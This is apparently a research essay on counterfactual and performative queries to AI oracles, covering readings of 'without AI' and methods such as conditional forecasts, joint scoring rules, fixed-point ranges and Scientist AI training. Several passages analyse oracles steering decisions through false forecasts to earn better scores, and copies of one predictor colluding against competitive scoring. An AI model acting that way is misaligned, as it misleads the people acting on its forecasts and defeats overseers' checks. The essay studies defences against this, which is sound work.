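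Later events might have been harder to predict, so Li and colleagues also compared DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1 on the same questions about late 2024. Only DeepSeek had training data from that period. Its average squared error was 0.136, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1, although it did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 on events that neither had seen. The models trained to reason showed larger signs of leakage than the others, even though 98.8% of their written reasoning didn't mention later events. So reading a model's reasoning isn't a reliable way to check whether it has ignored something.

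A current model prompted to describe a world without AI could fail in the same way. It might leave out chatbots but keep the research topics, chip prices and careers that resulted from them. Newer models may follow the instruction better, but a user can't easily check, because nobody knows the correct answer.

It is also unclear whether a model that accepts the supposition treats it as evidence or as an intervention. The closest experiment, in *Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025), gave models a short program that used a hidden random number, along with one input and the resulting output. The models had to work out what the output would have been with a different input and the same hidden number. Their accuracy was 25–40% lower than when they were told the number, and they mostly failed at inferring it from the original output. So they were better at changing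 an input than at abduction, the inference that has to come first.

*Better Think Thrice* (2026) suggests that such failures occur because models learn from records of what happened, which don't include the outcomes of the alternatives. But neither paper tests whether a model conditions or intervenes when the question could mean either. Lucas and Kemp's smoke alarm would make a simple test. If bacon and suitable air currents each have a 90% chance, a model that treats a silent alarm as evidence should put the probability of bacon at 0.09/0.19, or 47%, while one that treats the silence as an intervention should keep it at 90%.

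## How the same question yields different answers

To compare all these readings of "without AI", it helps to apply them to one small model. Suppose powerful AI exists only if there has been a boom in computing power and governments have given permission to build it. The boom has an 80% chance and permission has a 90% chance, independently of each other. Let G, P and A be 1 if the boom, the permission and the AI exist, and 0 if they don't. Let F be the number of important AI safety papers that researchers publish in a year. The equations are

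A = 1 if G = 1 and P = 1, and otherwise A = 0

F = 10 + 20G + 15A

A user asks how many papers there would be without AI. In the actual world, all three variables are 1 and F is 45 (these numbers are invented). The boom helps researchers even without AI, because it gives them faster computers.

### Seven calculations

If we hide one answer from its readers, the boom, the permission and the AI all remain. F is then still 45, assuming the answer has no effect on research.

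An intervention sets A to 0 and leaves G and P alone. With abduction, we first infer from the actual world that the boom happened, so F = 10 + 20 = 30. Without abduction, the boom keeps its 80% chance, so the expected value of F is 10 + 20 × 0.8 = 26. According to *Causality in the human niche* (2025), the calculation with abduction answers "all else being equal, what would have happened if...?", while the one without it answers "what would happen if...?"

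Conditioning treats the absence of AI as evidence about its causes. There is a 20% chance of no boom and an 8% chance of a boom without permission (0.8 × 0.1), so the chance of no AI is 28%. Given no AI, the chance of a boom is 0.08/0.28, or about 0.286, and the expected value of F is about 15.7.

For backtracking, take Lucas and Kemp's model with a stability of 0.5. The imagined world then has a boom with a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 and permission with a probability of 0.95. Given no AI, the chance of a boom is

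(0.9 × 0.05) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.310

and the expected value of F is about 16.2. Someone who backtracks through the boom alone keeps the permission and removes the boom, which leaves F = 10.

The last calculation conditions on A = 0 while keeping the observation that A = 1. No world fits both, so the result is zero divided by zero.

| Reading | Papers | World it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Hide one answer | 45 | Ours, except that nobody reads that answer |
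| Intervene, with abduction | 30 | The boom and the permission happened, but something outside the model removed AI |
| Intervene, without abduction | 26 | An average over worlds where something removed AI, with or without a boom |
| Condition on no AI | 15.7 | An average over ordinary worlds without AI, most of which had no boom |
| Backtrack, stability 0.5 | 16.2 | An average over worlds that tend to resemble ours, most of which still had no boom |
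| Backtrack through the boom | 10 | Governments gave permission, but there was no boom |
| Condition on no AI and on the AI we observed | Undefined | None |

The exact stability hardly affects F here if all background conditions share it. Rehder, Zheng and colleagues, in *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, fitted Lucas and Kemp's model to the judgments of 47 students and found a median stability of 0.264, about half of Lucas and Kemp's 0.53. Using the lower value only reduces F from 16.2 to 16.0. F changes much more if each background condition has its own stability, which Lucas and Kemp also allow. F is 24.2 if the boom has a stability of 0.9 and permission has 0.5, and 11.7 if the two values are swapped.

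Choosing the smallest change to the past doesn't give a single answer either. In *Transporting the Past*, Liu, Fatemi and Sra (2026) choose the background conditions that require the least total change from the actual ones. In this model, removing the boom and removing the permission are equally small changes. The first gives 10 papers and the second gives 30, and any mixture of the two is just as small a change. Liu and colleagues also have a version that requires the background conditions to be independent. This rules out the mixtures, because in a mixture a boom would imply no permission, but 10 and 30 remain tied.

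Backtracking through permission and intervening with abduction both give 30, but governments refused permission in the first world and gave it in the second. Two systems can therefore give the same number while modeling different worlds.

### Which system computes which answer

An oracle that learns from erasures reports 45, even if the user's question contains the words "without AI". After an erasure, the scoring system counts the papers that researchers actually published in a world with AI. Armstrong and O'Rourke's proof that the best answer is E(F|E) applies to whatever quantity the scoring system measures, so rewording the question doesn't change the answer unless the developers can also measure a different outcome.

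Prompting a predictive model is a form of conditioning. If its training data leaves open whether AI exists, and the prompt establishes only that AI doesn't exist, the prediction is 15.7. But a prompt usually contains other details. If it also mentions the boom, the model should infer that governments refused permission, and predict 30. If it instead mentions that governments gave permission, the model should infer that there was no boom, and predict 10.

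A predictor of the kind Hubinger and colleagues describe also has to allow for false reports. Suppose a news story saying that AI doesn't exist would appear in 99% of worlds without AI and in 1% of worlds with it, as fiction or by mistake. After reading the story, the model should still assign a 2.5% probability to AI existing, which raises the expected value of F to 16.5. Although the model has only conditioned on a story, this result is closer to the backtracking answer than to 15.7.

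Holtman's oracle plans in an edited causal model, so it intervenes. Holtman also considers a system that models the present as a readable list of physical objects. Designers can edit the list before the system starts planning, and in one of his examples they add a barrier around the system's hardware. They could use the same technique to delete every AI system from the list. The list comes from current observations, so it would still include the boom, and the answer would be 30. If the designers instead drew the starting conditions from general probabilities, the answer would be 26.

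The Scientist AI is harder to classify because its answer depends on how its dataset records AI. Bengio and colleagues want it to approximate a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from updating a set of initial beliefs on a fixed dataset. These probabilities are about true-or-false statements, and the dataset distinguishes a fact from somebody's claim about it. A user can therefore condition on AI being absent instead of on a story that says so, which avoids the problem of false reports. But if the dataset records AI as a direct observation, the result is undefined. If it contains only people's claims that AI exists, the system will describe a world where those claims are false, which answers the indicative question.

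Bengio and colleagues treat the system's own published predictions as variables to set by intervention. The same system could therefore intervene to predict what happens if nobody sees its answer, and condition to predict what happens if there is no AI. It could also intervene on whether AI exists, but it would then have to average over every causal model its data supports.

Suppose one of those models reverses the link between AI and the boom. If governments give permission, AI has an 80% chance of appearing, and the boom happens if and only if AI appears, because AI companies buy the chips. If governments refuse, there is no AI, but other industries still have an 80% chance of producing a boom. Every combination of G, P, A and F is as likely as in the original model. But removing AI from the actual world now removes the boom too, so F is 10 instead of 30. A system that gives the two models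 equal weight would report 20, which is wrong in both.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says that every query to a Scientist AI has one correct probability according to its world model. That can be true of each calculation in the table. But "without AI" doesn't specify which calculation to make, so the user could get the one correct answer to a question she didn't mean to ask.

### Why training data may not reveal the reading

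Suppose developers train a system on records of 10,000 simulated histories. On average, 7,200 have AI and 45 papers each, 800 have a boom but no AI and 30 papers each, and 2,000 have no boom and 10 papers each. A system that will answer "what if there had been no AI?" by intervening and one that will answer by conditioning can both fit these records perfectly. Both should also say 15.7 if the developers ask for the average number of papers in the histories without AI, because that question is about the records.

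The systems differ only when somebody picks a history with AI and asks how it would have gone without AI. No record contains the answer, since each history happened only once. Real training text includes people's answers to such questions, but people interpret the questions in different ways. For 21% of Rehder and colleagues' students, the best-fitting model was one in which a counterfactual is an ordinary conditional probability, regardless of what had happened. In the AI model, that interpretation gives 15.7.

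Counterfactual outcomes aren't recorded, so *Better Think Thrice* tests whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. Such tests can catch errors, but different readings of the question can all be consistent. For example, suppose we remove AI from the imagined world and then put it back. Intervention with abduction returns to 45 papers. So do conditioning and backtracking, because AI can exist only if both the boom and the permission do. Intervention without abduction returns to 41 because it doesn't use the fact that the boom happened.

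### A test in a simulated world

In a simulated world, developers know the correct answer under every reading. They could describe the rules and probabilities to a system, give it one history, and ask what F would have been if A had been 0. They should use invented names so that the system can't rely on what it has read about AI. Rehder and colleagues did something similar with made-up relationships between hormones in mice. The students in their study had to answer 11 questions about the causal system correctly before they could continue, and later also answered an ordinary version of each counterfactual question. The same procedure would show whether an AI system had understood the rules before anyone interpreted its counterfactual answers.

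One question isn't enough, because 15.7 and 16.2 are too close together. The developers should change the simulated world in ways that affect some readings more than others:

1. Lower the chance of permission from 90% to 50%. This changes the likely reason for AI's absence, so it affects conditioning and backtracking but neither kind of intervention.
2. Add a research grant that has a 50% chance and leads to 10 more papers, and say that researchers received it in the actual history. It has no connection to AI. Conditioning gives it a 50% chance in the imagined world, backtracking gives it 75%, and intervention with abduction keeps it for certain.
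3. Use the reversed model, where AI companies cause the boom. Only interventions should give a different answer.

| Reading | Original | Permission at 50% | Grant added | Reversed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervene, with abduction | 30 | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| Intervene, without abduction | 26 | 26 | 31 | 11.6 |
| Condition on no AI | 15.7 | 23.3 | 20.7 | 15.7 |
| Backtrack, stability 0.5 | 16.2 | 23.8 | 23.7 | 16.2 |

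Only the two interventions test whether the system knows what causes what, because backtracking, as von Kügelgen and colleagues showed, doesn't require that knowledge. Records from the original and reversed models look the same, so the developers would have to tell the system which model applies or let it see experiments. If they force A to 0, a boom still happens 80% of the time in the original model, compared with 8% in the reversed one, so ten or twenty runs would usually be enough to tell them apart.

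A system might also answer 26 because it can't do abduction, not because it reads the question that way. To tell which, the developers could add explicit versions of the question, such as "Someone removed AI from this history and changed nothing else. How many papers were there?" A system that answers 30 to this and 26 to the vaguer question can do abduction but doesn't interpret the vaguer question as requiring it. The developers should also ask whether the boom and the permission happened, since two worlds can have the same number of papers. Each question should start a new conversation, in case earlier answers influence later ones, as they did in the firing squad experiments.

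The test can't guarantee that a system will use the same reading outside the simulation. The system might intervene correctly on mouse hormones and still treat a story about a world without AI as fiction. But if its answers match no row of the table even in a simulated world with only three causes, nobody should rely on its answers about the real world.

### Choosing a reading for a purpose

Hiding one answer is the right choice for someone who only wants to stop a forecast from fulfilling itself. A funder planning next year's budget needs a forecast for a world with AI, where researchers will publish about 45 papers. Removing AI would also eliminate the forecast's influence, but it would make the forecast at least 15 papers too low. If other AI systems can guess the hidden answer, the funder has a reason to remove more than one answer from the imagined world, but not to remove AI from research.

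To estimate AI's effect, we need an intervention. With abduction, the effect in the actual history is 45 − 30 = 15 papers. Without abduction, the average effect is also 41 − 26 = 15 papers. Conditioning would give 45 − 15.7 = 29.3 papers, which includes 14.3 that are missing only because most worlds without AI had no boom. In the reversed model, though, AI causes the boom, and the effect is 35 papers. The user therefore needs the right causal model as well as the right reading of the question.

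Backtracking is more useful for diagnosis. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a production line stops whenever it receives a signal. An investigator asking how the line could have kept running without a fault should conclude that, in that case, there was no signal.

Choosing a reading is harder for someone who wants the research that people would have written without AI. Intervention with abduction keeps the boom, so its researchers are the best equipped. But they live in a world where AI should exist and inexplicably doesn't, and a language model might predict that they would write about that. Conditioning produces a world with an ordinary history, but that world usually has slow computers and only 10 papers a year.

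Backtracking through permission avoids both problems. The researchers have fast computers, publish 30 papers, and know that AI doesn't exist because governments refused permission. In a richer model, the refusal might also change what they studied, so the user would have to decide whether that was acceptable.

A user who wants research from the oracle, such as a proof, doesn't necessarily need an accurate account of what would have happened without AI. A valid proof by the imagined researchers is valid in our world too, even if a different group, or nobody, would have found it. She can therefore choose an imagined history in which the research is good and an AI is unlikely to have secretly written it. An economist measuring AI's effect can't choose this way, because the estimate is useful only if it is based on comparing our world with what would have happened without AI.

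### Whether the choice makes the answer arbitrary

A user who chooses how to read the question can also choose the result. A company that wants to exaggerate AI's contribution to research could condition and report 29 papers, while a critic could intervene and report 15. The answer may then seem to be a stipulation that depends on what somebody wants to hear, not on what the world is like.

But the answer depends on the equation for F as well as on the reading. Once the user has decided to intervene, the effect of AI is 15 papers only because the last term in that equation is 15A. If the true term were 5A, the effect would be 5 papers, whatever she wanted it to be. Holtman makes a related distinction between using a model as a theory and using it as a specification. Suppose the rules of a dice game say that the score is the sum of two dice, and somebody rolls two ones and writes down 12.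 The rules are false if they are a theory of what happens in the game, but if they specify how to play, the player made a mistake. Similarly, the reading specifies what the user wants to know, while the equation for F is a theory that evidence can refute. The company's mistake is to present the result of conditioning as AI's contribution.

This reply works well for intervention but less well for backtracking. Knowing that a user wants a plausible history doesn't determine how stable the boom should be compared with the permission, and that choice moved F from 11.7 to 24.2. General knowledge can help. *Complex antecedents and probabilities in causal counterfactuals* argues that the "if" part of a counterfactual often fits several interventions, and that people prefer the likelier scenarios. Losing only the boom is 18% likely (0.2 × 0.9) and losing only the permission is 8% likely, so this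 preference favors the history with 10 papers. But likelihood is a poor guide for a user who wants good research and has a legitimate reason to choose the other history.

Leaving the decision to the system only hides it. Von Kügelgen and colleagues sketch a way to combine intervention and backtracking in one model by adding a variable that records whether something outside the model set A. Whoever chooses the probability of outside interference also chooses how far the answer leans towards intervention. If the boom and the permission keep their ordinary probabilities, F is 17.3 when outside interference has a 5% chance and 23.8 when it has a 50% chance.

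A better solution is for the user to say what stays the same. In the AI model, one condition is enough. If the user asks how many papers there would be without AI but with the boom, the answer is 30 whether the system intervenes, conditions or backtracks, and it is also 30 in the reversed model. The answers to the original question differed only because the user hadn't said whether the boom still happened. A question about the real world leaves out much more, and the user can't list everything that might matter.

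## Prediction methods that avoid the imagined world

Someone who only wants a forecast that stays accurate after people read it may not need an imagined world. An investor usually wants a price forecast that accounts for its own influence, not a description of the economy without AI. She also wants to know that the oracle didn't choose the forecast for its effects. Researchers have proposed several ways to meet both needs without imagining a world that lacks the oracle, its readers or other AI systems.

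### Forecasting each decision separately

If a forecast affects events only by changing what people decide, the oracle can make a separate forecast for each possible decision. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* gives an exact condition for when this works. Let F be the forecast, A the decision that people make after reading it, and Y the outcome. The outcome given the decision is forecast-invariant if

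P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A)

In other words, once we know the decision, it makes no difference which forecast people read.

In the paper's Covid example, a government imposes social distancing if the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%. An outbreak always happens unless there is distancing, which always prevents it. No single forecast can be correct, because the true chance is 0% after any forecast above 50% and 100% after any other. The oracle can instead give two correct forecasts, a 100% chance without distancing and a 0% chance with it, and the government then chooses distancing.

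This fails if the forecast can also reach the outcome by another route. If frightened families stay at home before the government decides anything, the number of cases depends on the forecast as well as on the policy. The paper proves that if we know only which variables affect which, we can be sure a correct forecast exists only if every route from the forecast to the outcome passes through A. Users can close a route by describing decisions in more detail. *Joint Scoring Rules* gives the example of a professor choosing a restaurant for lunch. A professor who sees a forecast that they won't enjoy the food may order something cheap, which makes the forecast come true. Separate forecasts for each dish would prevent this.

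A harder problem is that forecasts about decisions nobody makes can't be scored. Suppose an old drug cures 50% of patients and a new drug cures 25%, and a doctor prescribes whichever has the higher forecast. If the oracle forecasts both rates accurately, the doctor prescribes the old drug, and the oracle's expected squared error is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If it instead forecasts 20% for the old drug and 25% for the new one, the doctor prescribes the new drug, and the expected error is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The oracle gets a better score with the false forecast because the new drug's results are easier to predict, and the false forecast is never tested because nobody takes the old drug.

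Even when a correct set of forecasts exists, the oracle may score better by reporting something else. *Conditional Forecasts* proves that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this in general.

The developers can subtract from the penalty an estimate of how unpredictable the outcome is, which is p(1 − p) if the true chance is p. The oracle then gains nothing by steering the doctor towards the more predictable drug, but it still receives no penalty for the false 20%. To make the estimate, the developers need at least two outcomes under the same forecast and decision. They can easily get these when there are many patients, but they cannot get them from a single election.

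To penalize a dishonest prediction about either drug, the doctor has to prescribe each drug at least occasionally. In a method that Chen and colleagues proposed in 2011, the developers divide each penalty by the probability that the doctor would choose that drug. The oracle's total expected penalty is then the sum of the expected penalties for both drugs, however rarely the doctor prescribes one of them. This total is 0.25 + 0.1875 = 0.4375 for an honest oracle and 0.34 + 0.1875 = 0.5275 for the oracle that says 20%. Like an erasure, this method uses a random draw to make the alternative happen occasionally. It also has a similar drawback, since some patients get the worse drug, and no government would agree to pick a disastrous policy at random.

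### Making predictors compete

*Joint Scoring Rules* removes the reward for steering without requiring random decisions. At least two predictors make forecasts, and each one's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. With two predictors and squared error, the first one's score is

(second predictor's error) − (first predictor's error)

Suppose both predictors estimate that the old drug cures 20% of patients and the new one 25%. The doctor prescribes the new drug, which is easier to predict, but both predictors still score zero because steering the doctor helped them equally.

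Either predictor could now do better by telling the truth. The doctor follows an "optimistic" rule, which uses the highest forecast for each drug. If one predictor changes its forecast for the old drug to 50%, the doctor prescribes the old drug. The honest predictor then has an expected error of 0.25 and the other has 0.34, so the honest one gains 0.09. Exaggerating doesn't help a predictor either. If one says that the new drug cures 90%, the doctor prescribes it, and an honest rival gains about 0.42.

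The main theorem concerns equilibria, in which no predictor can improve its expected score by changing only its own forecasts. If all the predictors know the true probabilities, then in every equilibrium the decision maker picks the option they would prefer if they knew those probabilities too, and all forecasts for that option are honest. A second theorem shows that, among scoring rules that treat all actions, outcomes and predictors alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this.

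The guarantee is weaker for options that nobody takes. Both predictors could say that the new drug cures 10% of patients, and neither would lose anything if the drug was never used. Real predictors also don't know the true probabilities, and may have different information. The guarantee depends on each predictor treating the others' forecasts as fixed. Two copies of one program that saw their answers as linked would expect to score zero whatever they said, so the competition would give them no reason to be honest.

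Some experimental support comes from a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, in which training deliberately rewarded models for steering the user's decision. An ordinary model became more accurate about the actions the user chose, but its accuracy across all actions improved at first and then fell sharply. The user did better with models that competed. Competition also removed steering that a model had already learned, and it did so faster than ending the reward for steering if the two competing forecasts differed slightly.

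### Reporting a range that nobody chose

Separate forecasts for each decision don't tell an investor what the price will be. For a question like that, Heitzig accepts that the answer will influence events and tries to stop the oracle from choosing among several fixed points. The oracle reports a set of values, C, instead of a single one. Readers may narrow this set down and act on any part of it, C′. Let f(C′) be the result if they do. Heitzig requires C to contain exactly the values that can result:

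C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}

Several sets may meet this condition, and the oracle must report the smallest, which is contained in all the others. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest set exists, because adding values to C never removes any of the possible results. The developers fix this rule in advance, so the oracle does not choose which set to report.

The calculation starts from the empty set, which represents a refusal to answer. In the start-up example, this gives the baseline of 40%. Each further value is the chance of success after the founder has read the previous one, so the sequence continues with 31%, 23% and 17% and approaches the fixed point at 10%. Heitzig proves that the oracle's answer runs from the starting value to this fixed point, here from 10% to 40%, if three conditions hold: the answer has to be an interval, a higher forecast never lowers the chance of success,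 and a range never leads to a result outside those of the individual values in it.

For company 20, the sequence starts at 6, the profit if no one reads the forecast, and approaches the fixed point of 10.5, so the oracle reports a range of 6 to 10.5. If investors react to the middle of this range, 8.25, the profit is 9.15, which is within the range. The width is also informative, because the range shrinks to a single number if the forecast has no effect.

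This method doesn't fully avoid the imagined world, because it starts from what would happen if the oracle gave no answer. It also requires knowing what would happen after many reports that nobody will publish. Heitzig lists this as an open problem, since only the published report has an outcome to learn from.

The range may also be too wide to be useful. In the worst case it is 0% to 100%, though this happens only when no narrower range meets the condition. The smallest interval leaves out the founder's other fixed points, 80% and 90%, because the sequence that starts at 40% never reaches them. Heitzig considers a variant that includes every fixed point, but its answer is 10% to 90%, which would hardly help the founder decide whether to quit her job. The smallest interval can also depend heavily on the starting value, so a small error there could change a discouraging answer into an encouraging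 one. In this example 80% is a tipping point, so starting at 79% gives a range of 10% to 79%, while starting at 81% gives 81% to 90%.

### Questions with no true answer to announce

The philosopher Jenann Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, discusses a device that has a red light and a green light and flashes the opposite of whatever prediction it receives. A short computer program can do this, even in a universe where the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens.

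More information or computing power doesn't help an oracle that has to announce its prediction to the device, because the announcement helps cause the flash. The oracle would have to predict its own prediction, revise it in light of the result, and repeat this forever. This problem disappears if the oracle keeps its prediction hidden, so the unread-answer query has an ordinary answer here. So does a conditional forecast such as "if the device receives 'green', it will flash red".

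Forecasting probabilities helps with some devices. If a device flashes green with probability 1 − p when the forecast chance of green is p, then a forecast of 50% is correct. But if a device always flashes green when the forecast is below 50%, and red otherwise, no forecast is correct. The true chance of green jumps from 100% to 0% at a forecast of 50% and never equals the forecast. The 1954 proofs that a correct public prediction exists assume there are no such jumps. Heitzig's method still gives an answer, but if the device flashes red when it gets no forecast, the smallest interval is 0% to 100%.

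Ismael also describes a question that leaves out the device: "Is the answer that you are about to display 'no'?" Both "yes" and "no" would be false answers. If we replace "no" with "yes" in the question, both answers would be true. The oracle can then pick whichever answer has the effects it prefers without saying anything false. Ismael compares this to making a decision, since whatever you conclude you will decide is what you decide.

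### Training that doesn't reward influence

An oracle with no preferences about the future would have no reason to exploit that freedom. Bengio and colleagues try to produce one by restricting what training can reward. They call the central part of their Scientist AI the Predictor.

*The Case for Scientist AI*, a plain-language account by the system's developer, LawZero, illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and wants to predict the result. The player can forecast a defeat and then lose on purpose. Consequence-invariant training is meant to remove this incentive by requiring that the training signal not depend on what the Predictor's answers cause.

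Unlike a consequence-blind oracle, the Predictor can forecast its own effects. If asked what profit company 20 will make after a forecast of 6 is published, it should predict 7.8. Training rewards it for how well its probabilities fit the data, not for raising the profit or making the profit easier to predict.

A separate program selects which forecast to publish, using written criteria that people can audit. It looks for a fixed point, and if there are several, it can choose the one with the least predicted harm. For the newspaper's forecast of a bank run, it would presumably publish the lowest fixed point, 10%. If there is no fixed point, it can publish the forecast that comes closest to being one. For the device that jumps at 50%, the closest forecast is 50%, which is still wrong by 50 percentage points.

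Developers could break the training rule by accident. Suppose they release two versions of the Predictor and keep the more accurate one. For company 20, a version that publishes 6 is off by 1.8, while a version that publishes 10.5 is exactly right. This test favors self-fulfilling forecasts, even if neither version was trying to influence anyone. Bengio and colleagues therefore rule out choosing between versions by their accuracy after release, but they allow later outcomes into the dataset for a new training run as ordinary records of what happened.

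They prove that their ideal target, the exact Bayesian posterior, is consequence-invariant in a formal sense. If we swap the labels on possible futures in a way that leaves the past and all the initial probabilities unchanged, its answers follow the labels. It doesn't favor one future over an equally likely one. A real Predictor only approximates this target, so they also prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous one:

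P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

"Dangerous" means that the system's published answers would raise the chance of some specified harm by more than an agreed amount. If all possible Predictors are grouped by training error, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply such a share. The chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most R times C. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, this bound is one in a million. If C is instead a billion, the bound is 1, so it is useless.

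The proof is a few lines of algebra, but the safety argument depends almost entirely on the sizes of C and R, which nobody can calculate directly. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because the harms they consider would require many coordinated errors, and that C is modest because nothing in training steers the Predictor towards those errors. Both arguments are plausible but unproven. The bound also covers only a single Predictor, so it doesn't address several oracles that learn from one another's effects.

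The system's safety check also uses the unread-answer query. Before publishing an answer, the system compares the chance of harm if it publishes with the chance of harm if it returns no prediction. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the steps a 55% chance of working, but it also estimates a 30% chance that publishing this number would cause harm, so the system withholds it. Past refusals are poor evidence of what happens without an answer because, unlike random erasures, they occur mostly when a question is dangerous.

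### What people would have done without AI

These methods all deal with an answer's influence on its own accuracy. The AI-free query has a different problem, which remains even if the answer influences nothing. In the model where AI requires a boom in computing power and government permission, suppose that no forecast affects how many safety papers researchers publish, so the number of papers given the absence of AI is forecast-invariant. The conditional forecast is still 15.7 papers, while an intervention that keeps the boom gives 30. *Conditional Forecasts* treats a conditional forecast as a forecast of a decision's effects only when nothing else influences both the decision and the outcome, but here the boom influences both AI and research.

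Developers could score a prediction about what will happen if governments ban AI next year, provided the ban happened. But nobody can now make it true that AI was never built, so there would be no outcome to score competing predictors against. Heitzig's range would shrink to a single number, because publishing an answer today can't change a world where the oracle never existed. Whether that number was 15.7 or 30 would depend on how the oracle interpreted "without AI", and a Predictor that doesn't choose answers for their consequences could honestly give either.
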